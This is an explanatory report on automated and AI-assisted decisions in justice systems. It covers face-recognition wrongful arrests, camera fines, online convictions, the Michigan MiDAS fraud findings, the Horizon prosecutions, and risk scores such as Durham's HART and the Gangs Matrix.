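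Richardson learned of the warrant when he called the police to his home about an unrelated disturbance. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. His timesheets showed that he had been at work nearly 400 miles away when the car was sold, and prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. By then he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children. In Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*, his wife said they had also lost their car because the family had depended on his income. There is no public report of a lawsuit by Richardson.

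Work and bank records cleared all three people. Such records are useful because they do not depend on what a person looks like. A forthcoming EU rule will require a second officer to compare the same two faces in many searches, but this does not add evidence that is independent of appearance.

### What counts as corroboration

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after software matched his driving licence photograph to a man who had stolen watches from a shop, and a line-up appeared to confirm the match. They held him for about 30 hours. His was the first wrongful arrest of this kind to come to light in the United States. The city later paid him $300,000 and agreed to new rules, which bar officers from requesting an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a line-up. Indiana has since put a similar rule into state law, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions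 ban police from using face matching.

Detroit's rule would probably have prevented the warrants for Dillon and Richardson, unless the police had found other evidence. It might not have helped Lipps, because the Fargo police relied on another weak form of confirmation, an officer's own comparison of pictures, instead of a line-up.

In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled that the constitution forbids an arrest "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Alain Vizcay Osorio, a Nebraska man, had sued after being arrested over a suspicious cheque that someone had tried to cash at a Kentucky bank. Meredith also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless they violated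 a clearly established right.

The ruling allows the case to continue but doesn't settle the facts or what counts as corroborating a match. Fargo says its investigators also used other methods, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office can point to two witnesses. The sheriff, T.K. Waters, had said after Dillon's arrest that if anyone offered him a face match as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office. His investigators had more than a face match against Richardson, but all the other evidence depended on the match.

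### Why the true total is unknown

By April 2024, the ACLU knew of seven wrongful arrests in the United States that involved a false face match, and by June 2026 it knew of 15. Some of the newly reported arrests were several years old, so the increase does not necessarily mean that such arrests became twice as common. In more than half of the 15 cases, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a line-up.

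Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* describes a wrongful arrest that took almost five years to become public. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, was arrested in 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the suspect to an email list for police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through face-matching software and replied with her name. The detectives did their own comparison of the pictures and did not tell the court about the software. Williams spent six months in jail and lost her job.

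If the police do not mention a face recognition search, the defendant may never learn about it. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the detective in Osorio's case wrote only that he had found the mugshot with "investigative tools". Osorio was arrested in January 2025, but he is not on the ACLU's published list of 14 people or among the cases in Dillon's lawsuit, so the true number of wrongful arrests is probably at least 16. Innocent people who plead guilty to get out of jail are even less likely to be counted.

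The known cases also cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody has published the number of searches that led to arrests. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, so fifteen mistakes would be a tiny share of all searches in the country. But the people who found out about the face match, got a lawyer and had a documented alibi are unlikely to be the only ones wrongly arrested.

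### Error rates by demographic group

Six of the first seven people on the ACLU's list were Black. Some of the more recent cases, including those of Dillon and Kimberlee Williams, involved white people. Because the list is short and because of how its cases were collected, it cannot show how much more often the software fails for one group than another. Laboratory tests can measure that difference because the testers know who is in each picture.

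The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms in 2019 and found that false positives varied far more between demographic groups than false negatives did. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms wrongly matched strangers 10 to 100 times more often in some groups than in others. In one-to-many searches of American mugshots, Black women had the highest rates of false positives. The differences depended heavily on the algorithm, and some of the most accurate ones showed little or none. The top-ranked algorithms in more recent NIST tests show "very low differentials", according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Those results are reassuring only where police use one of those algorithms with pictures as good as the ones in the test.

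The National Physical Laboratory tested the face search that British police were using in the Police National Database, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. The laboratory measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database returned at least one false candidate. At a low threshold, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm, which had shown no statistically significant bias in testing.

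Even if a face-matching algorithm has equal error rates across groups, wrongful arrests might not be spread equally among them. If the police have arrested and photographed a larger share of one group, its members appear more often in a mugshot gallery and have more chances to be mistaken for a suspect.

### What the police gain

The threshold also affects how many leads a search produces. According to documents that the Guardian reported in December 2025, British police leaders raised the threshold on the national system after they learned of the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the leaders reversed the change a month later. The figures don't show how many of the lost leads would have identified the right person.

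There is more evidence on arrests from live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from it in the year to September 2025, and 10 false alerts among more than three million faces scanned. A watchlist contains thousands of faces instead of millions, which reduces false matches, and an officer can speak to the person on the spot before deciding on an arrest. Lipps and Richardson had no such conversation before judges signed their arrest warrants. The London figures do not show how many of the 962 people the police would have caught anyway, and they provide little evidence on how useful it is to search tens of millions of photographs for the face in a blurred picture.

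## Fines, findings and convictions produced by computers

A face match gives the police a lead, and they still have to build a case around it. With a speed or seatbelt camera, the camera's record is usually the whole case, and most people pay the fine without a court looking at it. These fines rarely create a criminal record, but the penalty points can lead to people losing their driving licence, and with it any job that involves driving. Other computer systems have had much more serious results. A Michigan state agency used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of benefit fraud, and British courts relied on faulty accounting software to convict hundreds of people who ran post offices.

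### From photograph to fine

The Australian state of Queensland uses cameras to catch drivers who hold a phone and people who travel in the front without a seatbelt. The cameras photograph the number plate and front seats of every vehicle that passes, according to the Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*. Image-recognition software then deletes the pictures in which it detects no possible offence. If it detects one, a reviewer at the camera supplier checks the picture, and two officials at the Queensland Revenue Office then decide whether to send a fine. The recipient can pay it or contest it in court.

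The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the number of cases at each stage in 2024.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | |
| Reviews by the supplier's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviews by the revenue office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% |

The first figure is larger than the number of vehicles because the software can check one photograph for both phones and seatbelts. The last figure includes some fines that the state later withdrew.

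The software cleared almost 99% of assessments, so for most drivers the decision was solely automated and went in their favour. Its flags were far less reliable. Only about 4% ended in a fine, and if the state had sent a fine for every flag, it would have sent about 24 times as many. The high number of flags is partly deliberate. The auditors explain that more reviews let people check more of the software's work while its accuracy improves. But it means that innocent drivers rely mainly on the people who review the pictures to protect them from a fine.

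Avinash Singh, a traffic lawyer interviewed for WhichCar's *Drivers urged to challenge AI camera fines as accuracy concerns grow*, says that Australian cameras have mistaken wallets, glasses cases and battery packs for phones. He also says that drivers cannot find out how carefully anyone checked the image. Because Singh defends these drivers, he mostly meets people who have something to dispute.

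Western Australia issued nearly 54,000 seatbelt notices from AI cameras between October 2025 and April 2026, according to state figures reported by Lam Giang (2026) in *Hàng nghìn tài xế bị camera AI phạt oan*. Staff had looked at the images before sending the notices. About 3,400 people asked for a review, and the state withdrew more than 2,000 notices, which is over 60% of those reviewed but less than 4% of those issued. Officials prefer the second figure and take it to mean that most people accept they did wrong.

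Neither percentage is an error rate. People with a good case are more likely to ask for a review, which raises the first figure. Others pay a fine they could have beaten because disputing it is too much trouble, which lowers the second. A withdrawn notice also doesn't necessarily mean the camera made a mistake. Many of the disputed fines concerned passengers, often children, who had slipped the belt under an arm, and the state may have been lenient with the driver.

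Elli Figomnari, a disability support worker, was one of the people who asked for a review. She risked losing her licence after the cameras recorded a client with a neurological disorder sitting in her car without a proper seatbelt. The state took more than two months to cancel three of her four penalties.

Drivers who pay a fine promptly can also end up worse off than drivers who have not paid, even when the cases against them share the same defect. In November 2026, South Australia's police withdrew 8,383 fines from mobile speed cameras because staff had tested the equipment while it was operating, although the rules require testing beforehand. They refused to refund the 70,184 fines that drivers had already paid over the same period, according to Tiền Phong's *Hủy 8.000 vé phạt nguội vì lỗi sử dụng camera tốc độ* (2026). The police maintain that the cameras were accurate and that the problem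 concerned only the evidence.

### Errors outside the picture

A reviewer can catch only the mistakes that are visible in the image. In September 2023, the Queensland government admitted that its phone and seatbelt cameras had led to double penalty points for drivers who should have received the ordinary number. Information Age's *AI seatbelt camera wrongly fined 1,842 drivers* gives the total in its title, and Mulach's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong* adds that 626 people had their licences wrongly suspended. All the drivers had committed an offence, and officials had checked the photographs. Those checks could not have revealed the error because it was in the program, and the government blamed it on a human "input" mistake.

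On some motorways in England, the speed limit changes with the traffic, and signs above the road display the current limit. Speed cameras there have to apply the limit the driver saw, but 154 of them sometimes failed to register the change when the displayed limit changed rapidly. For example, a camera could wrongly record a driver as speeding for doing 58 mph just after the sign had gone from 40 back up to 60.

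The affected cameras activated wrongly about 2,650 times between 2021 and 2025, out of roughly 6 million activations, according to the transport minister's *Written statement to Parliament* of December 2025. Not every wrong activation led to a penalty. The errors, about one in every 2,300 activations, were too rare to stand out in statistics, and each looked like an ordinary case of speeding.

The fault came to light because one driver's dashcam footage showed a mismatch between the sign and the camera. In January 2025, Avon and Somerset police alerted National Highways, the company that runs the roads. Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas caused* (2026) reports that an independent review by Tracy Westall concluded the problem might have gone undetected without that footage. Westall also counted ten missed opportunities to deal with it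 sooner. Evidence from outside the system behind the accusation cleared the driver, as it did the people wrongly arrested after a face match.

In November 2026 the Home Office revoked the cameras' type approval, the certification that makes it easier to use a device's data as evidence in court. The government says it has offered redress to everyone it could identify and contact. Hansard's *Motorway Speed Cameras* records that peers discussing the fault in January asked whether drivers had got their money back and had their points removed. Both are easy to do, but a driving job that someone lost along with their licence may have gone to somebody else.

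### One speed limit, 52 programs

Software can also produce very different results even when the data are correct and the law looks simple. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Shay, Hartzog and colleagues (2013) recorded a car's speed during a commute of about an hour. They gave the data and the speed limits to 52 programmers and asked each to independently write a program to issue speeding tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit.

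In an invented example, a device records a car's speed once a second on a road with a limit of 65 mph. The car does 66 mph for ten minutes, drops to 64 for two seconds, then does 66 for another ten minutes. A program that tickets every reading over the limit issues 1,200 tickets. One that treats each unbroken stretch of speeding as an offence issues two, one that ignores brief dips issues one, and one that allows a margin of 5 mph issues none. All four programmers could say they had applied the speed limit, because the limit does not specify when one offence ends and the next begins, or how much speeding is too little to ticket.

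Police officers decide such questions at the roadside, and their decisions vary from driver to driver, while a programmer decides once for everybody, often without realising there is a choice to make. When Shay and colleagues told some programmers to enforce the letter of the law and others to enforce its intent, the first group's programs were much harsher.

The programmers had no legal training, and a real agency would give more detailed instructions and test the result before fining anyone. That would make the programs more consistent, but somebody would still have to choose the tolerance and define the offence. Deployed systems contain such choices. According to Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined*, the English motorway cameras had a programmed delay of 17.33 seconds after a sign changed. The delay may have let some drivers off after the limit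 dropped. In Queensland, officials judge seatbelt pictures by internal "business rules", and a member of the Queensland Parliament had to submit a formal question asking the government what they were.

### Conviction by accepting an offer

Paying a fine at once normally ends the matter. If the case goes further in England and Wales, it often enters the single justice procedure, introduced in 2015, in which one magistrate decides a minor case on paper. The defendant receives the charge and a statement of the facts and has 21 days to plead. A defendant who pleads guilty can give reasons for a lighter penalty. If the defendant does not reply, the magistrate decides the case anyway.

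Most people do not reply to the notices, with about 71% failing to do so in 2020, according to *Judicial Review and Courts Bill* (2022), a briefing by the law reform organisation JUSTICE. Prosecutors send the notices by first-class post or email, so people who have moved may never see them. The Ministry of Justice (2025) told Parliament that a defendant who did not know about the case can make a statutory declaration, which revokes the conviction and restarts the process.

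A magistrate's involvement does not guarantee much scrutiny. In August 2024 the chief magistrate ruled that train companies had used the single justice procedure for fare offences it did not cover. The ruling affected about 74,000 prosecutions, all of which had gone before a magistrate.

Parliament has also created a procedure for convicting without a magistrate, the "automatic online conviction", under sections 16G to 16M of the *Magistrates' Courts Act 1980*, in force since November 2023. A prosecutor can offer it to an adult or an organisation after serving a written charge and a single justice procedure notice. The offence must be a summary offence, the kind that magistrates' courts deal with, must carry no prison sentence, and must be named in regulations approved by both Houses of Parliament.

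The defendant receives an electronic notice explaining the offer and can accept it by replying online that they plead guilty and agree to the conviction and to a penalty fixed in advance. Under section 16H, this acceptance convicts the defendant, and no official weighs the evidence or the plea. Under section 16G, *The automatic online conviction option*, the law treats an acceptance that purports to come from the defendant as the defendant's own. If a relative or an impostor accepted the offer, the defendant would have a conviction and need to get it undone. Lord Marks pointed out in Hansard's *Committee (2nd Day)* (2022) that the scheme can also put penalty points on a driving licence.

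The procedure is not in use. In December 2023 the government laid draft regulations for three offences: travelling on a train without a valid ticket, travelling on a tram without one, and fishing with a rod without a licence. It withdrew them on 23 January 2024, and the UK Parliament's *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2023) page lists them as unable to become law. There is no sign of a replacement, and until one passes, prosecutors cannot offer the procedure for any offence.

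JUSTICE opposed the scheme while it was still a bill, objecting that no magistrate would hear mitigation and that people with an arguable defence might plead guilty because it is quick. It also pointed to a fault in the courts' computer system that had wrongly entered guilty pleas for more than 5,000 defendants. Fair Trials' *Online guilty pleas* adds that the scheme does too little to secure legal advice for defendants or to protect those who are vulnerable or speak little English.

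The government's main defence of computerised convictions is that nobody has to use the procedure. The Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980* (2024) calls the option "entirely voluntary" and says defendants have a short cooling-off period to change their minds. Defendants who want to offer mitigation can choose the single justice procedure or a hearing instead. In an earlier response, reported in Legal Futures' *Computer says ‘guilty’*, the ministry said that nobody would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm" and that courts could set aside a conviction if the defendant had not understood the consequences.

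The regulations, not the computer, would set the sentence. Because the scheme is voluntary, it also deals with mitigation reasonably well, provided that defendants realise what they are giving up. JUSTICE's worry about poor response rates seems misplaced, because someone who ignores the offer stays in the existing procedure. But making the scheme voluntary does little about convenience pleas, which are voluntary by definition, and nothing about software faults. A magistrate has at least a chance of noticing a guilty plea that contradicts the rest of the file. Under section 16H, a plea that the system recorded by mistake would look like a completed conviction, and the defendant would have to discover it and show that they never agreed.

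A conviction for any of the three offences in the draft would usually have little effect on employment. The offences are not "recordable", so the police do not normally enter them on the Police National Computer, and a background check would be unlikely to show them. The single justice procedure dealt with no recordable offences in the year to September 2024, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Convictions* (2025). But an applicant who is asked about unspent convictions must still declare the conviction, and a conviction that led to a fine stays unspent for a year.

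The ministry intended to review the scheme within two years with a view to adding more offences, which would increase its consequences. Its impact assessment, *Online convictions/statutory fixed fine*, counted around 890,000 cases a year involving summary offences that carry no prison sentence and have no identifiable victim. In Hansard's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2021), critics in the Commons complained that the government had released no figures on how people plead in the online system already used for motoring offences.

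### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The system compared what people reported when they claimed unemployment benefits with what their employers reported, and treated discrepancies as possible fraud.

MiDAS created many of the discrepancies itself. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread the total evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and then claims benefits for eight weeks, truthfully reporting no earnings. MiDAS would divide the $6,500 by 13 and assign her $500 for every week, so she would appear to have hidden $4,000 of income from the agency over the eight weeks she claimed benefits.

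MiDAS then sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking once they were back in work. They had ten days to answer multiple-choice questions about whether and why they had misled the agency. If they did not reply, MiDAS issued a finding of fraud by default. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the benefits. It took the money from wages and tax refunds, which was how some people first learned of the accusation.

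The agency stopped making findings by computer alone in 2015, after claimants began to sue. It then reviewed 22,427 of these findings and found that 93% were wrong. A later, wider review found that 85% of 40,195 computer-only findings were wrong. Staff involvement did not make findings reliable either. In a further 22,589 cases, where a member of staff had played some part, the agency found that 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference in error rates does not show how much the staff helped.

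These error rates are similar to the share of flags from Queensland's camera software that did not lead to a fine, about 96%. The comparison is loose, because some of those flags may have been correct but too unclear to act on. Still, it suggests that the main difference between the two systems was when the output was checked, rather than the quality of the software. Queensland had people look at each flag before anyone received a demand for money, while Michigan mostly sent the demand first and left the claimant to find the mistake.

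A MiDAS finding was an administrative decision rather than a conviction, so it did not by itself give anyone a criminal record. An employer could still learn of it, because an agency that takes money from someone's wages has to ask the employer to deduct it. Some claimants went bankrupt. The agency refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that victims could also sue the state for damages. The state settled their case for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped.

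### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In 1999, the Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its British branches. Horizon was built by a company that later became part of Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to make up any shortfall in their accounts. Bugs in Horizon could create a shortfall when no money was missing. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, saw her shortfall double while she was following instructions from the Post Office's helpline.

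The Post Office could prosecute people without involving the police. It accused subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting, and together with other prosecutors it secured more than 900 convictions. Hamilton pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. Others who had done nothing wrong made the same bargain to stay out of prison. A plea made under that pressure is much more serious than a convenience plea to a ticket offence, but in both cases the defendant's admission is enough to convict, so nobody has to test the evidence.

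Those who did fight their cases faced a common-law presumption that a machine was in order at the relevant time unless there was evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, considered this too burdensome, and Parliament repealed it. The courts returned to the common-law presumption just as Horizon was spreading through the branches.

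There are sensible reasons for the presumption. Without it, a drink-driver could make the prosecution call an expert to testify that the breathalyser worked, and a burglar could do the same over phone records that nobody seriously doubts. Defendants with a real reason to question the machine can still do so.

In the Horizon cases, however, Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of bugs. Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about the system's faults before her trial in 2010 and did not get what they needed. The jury convicted her of theft, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Under the old rule, the Post Office would at least have had to certify that Horizon was working. It could have produced a witness who said so, and Misra might still have been convicted, but the burden of showing that the system worked would have been on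 the side with the error logs.

The evidence came out only when 555 claimants brought a civil case. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including those of Hamilton and Misra, but at that pace many subpostmasters would have died before the courts reached their cases. Parliament therefore passed the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024*, which quashed the remaining qualifying convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland together and provided for the deletion of cautions. By then people had lived for up to two decades with criminal records for dishonesty, which are among the worst to show an employer hiring someone to handle money.

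The presumption remained law after the convictions were overturned. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether and how to change it. The consultation closed that April, but the law had not changed by the end of the year. Bringing back section 69 would revive the old complaint about breathalysers and phone records. A group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall proposed a narrower rule in 2020. A party relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known bugs, security problems and changes, and would have to prove the system reliable only if these disclosures gave cause for doubt. This would have helped Misra, since Fujitsu kept a log of Horizon's known errors. It would have helped the driver with the dashcam less, because National Highways did not yet know that its cameras had a fault.

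## Risk scores and language models in caution and charging decisions

Horizon supplied the evidence for prosecutions, but other software is used later, when the police have a suspect and must decide whether to drop the case, give a caution, offer a diversion programme or bring a charge. Risk scores have influenced that choice by forecasting whether a suspect will offend again. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, can influence it by writing parts of the file that an officer or prosecutor reads before deciding.

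### A score that controlled access to diversion

In 2016 Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), developed with criminologists at the University of Cambridge, to score people it had arrested. HART sorted suspects into three classes by the offences they were likely to commit over the next two years. "High risk" meant a suspect was likely to commit a new serious offence, such as murder, wounding, robbery, or a sexual or firearms offence. "Moderate risk" meant only less serious offences were likely, and "low risk" meant none were.

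The risk label affected who could avoid a conviction through a diversion programme called Checkpoint. According to Durham Constabulary's *Application for Goldstein Award*, suspects were eligible if they were adults who lived locally, their offence was on an approved list, they had admitted it or there was enough evidence to charge them, and they scored "moderate" on the forecasting model. Participants signed a four-month contract with up to five conditions, such as not reoffending, making amends to the victim and attending drug treatment. If they broke the contract, the police could prosecute them for the original offence. If they completed it, they avoided a conviction. In the Texas study of diversion, avoiding a conviction made a large difference to later employment.

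The programme aimed to turn moderate risks into low ones, which was a reason to exclude people who seemed unlikely to reoffend anyway. But under this rule, a suspect with a low score could receive a caution or a conviction, while one with a worse forecast could avoid both.

Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, describe HART as advisory and say that custody officers, who decide what happens to people after an arrest, kept their discretion. HART's designer, Geoffrey Barnes, and Durham's head of criminal justice, Sheena Urwin, co-wrote the paper. Its description fits the decision to charge, which an officer still had to make. It fits Checkpoint less well, because a moderate score was a condition of entry. If staff applied that condition as written, the charge was an AI-influenced decision, but exclusion from Checkpoint was in substance solely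 automated.

### How HART produced a forecast

Urwin (2016) explains in her master's thesis, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, that the designers built the model from about 104,000 "custody events" between 2008 and 2012. In each event, Durham police detained someone and decided what to do next, and the designers knew what had happened over the following two years.

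HART used a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions that ends in a label. In an invented example, the first question is whether the suspect is under 25, and the second is whether the police have arrested him in the past year. If both answers are yes, the label is high risk. HART had 509 trees, each built from a different random selection of past cases and predictors. Its forecast was the label that the most trees produced.

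The trees used 34 predictors. Most described the suspect's history with the police, such as the number of earlier offences of each type, the time since the last one and the suspect's age at the first. Others were age, gender and two measures of where the suspect lived. HART also counted police intelligence reports on the suspect, regardless of whether they were true. People forecast as low risk averaged fewer than two such reports, and people forecast as high risk averaged 71.

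HART's final label did not show how close the vote had been. Urwin ran HART on old cases, including one of a 34-year-old man arrested for drink-driving in 2013. The trees cast 198 votes for low risk, 196 for moderate and 115 for high. In a live case, a margin of two votes out of 509 could have decided whether somebody was eligible for Checkpoint. Tracing the reason for the result would have been difficult, because the trees contained more than 4.2 million decision points.

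### Which errors the designers tried to avoid

The designers considered it much worse to label a suspect low risk who then committed a serious offence than to raise a false alarm, so they adjusted the model to avoid the first error and accepted more false alarms. In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, Barnes argues that custody officers cannot know how likely a suspect is to cause serious harm and are frightened of getting it wrong. His colleague Lawrence Sherman adds that good forecasts would also help the many harmless suspects whom the police detain longer than necessary.

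Urwin tested HART on 14,882 custody events from 2013, which the designers had not used to build it. The table converts her results to a rate per 1,000 events.

| Forecast | Later arrested for a serious offence | Later arrested for a less serious offence | Not arrested again | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 63 | 100 | 22 | 185 |
| Moderate risk | 49 | 325 | 136 | 510 |
| Low risk | 7 | 58 | 240 | 305 |

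HART correctly labelled 62.8% of people, below the 68.5% its designers estimated when they built it. Labelling everyone moderate risk would have been correct for 48.3%.

Barnes described HART as 98% accurate at avoiding the most dangerous error, meaning that only about 2% of the people it labelled low risk were later arrested for a serious offence. But of every 1,000 people, 119 were later arrested for a serious offence, and HART had labelled 63 of them (53%) high risk. Two-thirds of the people it labelled high risk had no such arrest.

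In *How do 'technical' design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, Yeung and Harkens (2023) object that the weighting ignored the presumption of innocence. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting the innocent is worse, whereas HART's designers preferred to overestimate the danger a suspect posed. Urwin acknowledges the ethical problem but considers it reasonable to prioritise protecting the public from serious harm.

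Urwin's argument is stronger for bail than for diversion. An officer who releases a dangerous suspect on bail may put somebody at immediate risk. However, Yeung and Harkens point out that high and low labels both made a suspect ineligible for Checkpoint. Labelling a dangerous person low-risk, the error the designers worked hardest to prevent, would therefore not have let that person into the programme.

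The errors that mattered for Checkpoint were those between the moderate label and the high or low labels. About a third of the people who went on to commit only less serious offences were labelled high or low, so they would have been ineligible. HART also gave a moderate label to 41% of those later arrested for a serious offence. The other entry conditions would have excluded some of them, but the weighting did little to prevent these errors.

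### HART against custody officers

For the pilot, Durham asked custody officers to make their own forecasts without seeing HART's. In the first 888 cases, from September to November 2016, the officers and HART agreed 56% of the time. Officers rarely chose the extremes. They forecast high risk for 6% of suspects, compared with HART's 15%, and agreed with only about one in ten of HART's high-risk forecasts. Urwin suggests that officers chose "moderate" when unsure, to avoid a serious mistake in either direction.

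Two years after the pilot's last forecasts, Barnes compared them with what the suspects had done. HART had been right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%, according to *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022). HART had a clearer advantage in identifying people who would stay out of trouble. Of the suspects it labelled low risk, 78.8% did so, compared with 66.5% of those the officers labelled low risk.

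A random choice between HART's three labels would be right only a third of the time, so the campaign group Fair Trials was unfair to call the system's overall result no better than flipping a coin. But the gain over experienced officers was small for a system that took years to build and test. The study also kept the officers' forecasts separate from HART's, so it cannot show whether officers would make better decisions if they saw its scores.

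Barnes also argued that HART was more consistent than officers, because it applied the same rules to every suspect while each officer develops their own. If those rules are wrong, however, the same mistake affects every suspect they cover. HART also used only Durham's own records. It labelled one man low risk, by 454 votes, although police could find his history of domestic abuse incidents in other force areas on national databases.

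Durham police stopped using HART in September 2020, citing the resources needed to keep updating the model and to meet ethical and legal requirements. The model needed updating because crime and policing change. In the 2013 data, for example, HART labelled 53% of people later arrested for serious offences as high-risk, whereas its designers had estimated 73%.

Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* reports that the force scored 12,200 people over a period that ran until 2021. Durham has not released figures on how many of them it charged or diverted after a forecast, so nobody can say how many were convicted because of a wrong label.

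### What a score learns from arrests

HART's two measures of location, the first part of the suspect's postcode and a marketing product called Mosaic, attracted the most criticism. Mosaic, from the credit-reference company Experian, sorted households into types with names such as "Disconnected Youth" and "Asian Heritage". Its data included benefits, exam results and names linked to ethnicity, according to the privacy group Big Brother Watch (2019).

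In BBC News' *Durham police criticised over 'crude' profiling*, Urwin replied that the force had worked with Experian to understand local communities better, and that custody sergeants made the final decision. Experian said its descriptions tried to avoid stereotypes. Durham nevertheless dropped Mosaic less than three weeks after Big Brother Watch publicised its use in 2018. The published results do not show how much Mosaic affected individual forecasts.

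Removing Mosaic did not solve a more basic problem. HART was trained on arrests, which depend on what people do, but also on where the police patrol, whom they stop and which offences people report. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people shoplift in each of two neighbourhoods. The police arrest 10 in the first and 20 in the second, where they have twice as many patrols. A model trained on these arrests will rate people from the second neighbourhood as twice as likely to offend. If the police respond by moving patrols there, they may arrest 5 in the first and 25 in the second the following year. A model retrained on that year's arrests will rate people from the second neighbourhood as five times as likely to offend, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

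HART's developers warned in 2017 that the postcode could create a feedback loop if the police concentrated on the areas with the highest forecasts. There is no published evidence that this happened in Durham. Police used HART to assess people already in custody, and sending officers to particular areas would have been a separate decision.

Arrests are also an unreliable measure of what a particular person has done. Urwin examined three suspects whom HART had labelled low risk but who, according to the data, then committed a serious offence. The first was arrested for rape and the second for sexual offences against a child, but the police took no further action against either. The third was the man arrested for drink-driving, who was later charged with arson and wounding and found not guilty. The study counted all three as dangerous people whom HART had wrongly labelled low risk.

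These outcomes support Yeung and Harkens's argument that HART should have been described as predicting arrests, not offences. They do not prove that the men were innocent, and three cases out of 108 such errors cannot show how common these outcomes were. Yeung and Harkens also argue that a decision based on a forecast of arrest may be unlawful if the law requires the officer to consider whether someone will commit a crime. HART's predictors also counted every previous time in custody, so an arrest that ended in an acquittal, like that of the man in the bar fight, could worsen a person's next forecast.

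Convictions are a stricter measure than arrests, but they usually take much longer to record and leave out crimes that nobody could prove. The probation service's Offender Group Reconviction Score, which appears in reports to judges before sentencing, counts only proven reoffending, so a mistaken arrest that goes no further does not count against the person. The score still depends on policing, because people are rarely convicted of offences that the police never looked for.

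### The Gangs Matrix and other police scores

A label can lead to more police contact without anyone retraining a model. The Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Matrix after the London riots of August 2011. It listed people suspected of involvement in gang violence and gave each a red, amber or green score for the harm they might do. Officers could see the list and scores on their phones.

Some people on the list had no convictions. According to Yeung and Harkens, an officer, school, council or health service could put someone forward if more than one source supported the suspicion. Supporting evidence could include being related to a listed person, being stopped with that person or sharing social media posts about a gang. The score took account of past violence and any intelligence about violence or weapons from the previous six months, but the police never published the formula.

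Police stopped and searched people on the Matrix more often than they did the general population, put them under closer surveillance, and arrested them for minor offences. Each extra search could produce new intelligence that might keep the person's score high. People had less contact with officers after the police removed them from the list. This suggests that being on the list attracted police attention, although the police may have removed people who were already causing less trouble.

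In 2018 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the police's use of the Matrix broke the law. The Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims from suspected gang members, and the police kept informal lists and shared data with other bodies without proper controls. They had also failed to consider its effect on equality, although it disproportionately listed Black men. The Met retired the Matrix in February 2024 and replaced it with the Violence Harm Assessment. Being listed on the Matrix was not a criminal record, but like other police intelligence it could appear on an enhanced certificate.

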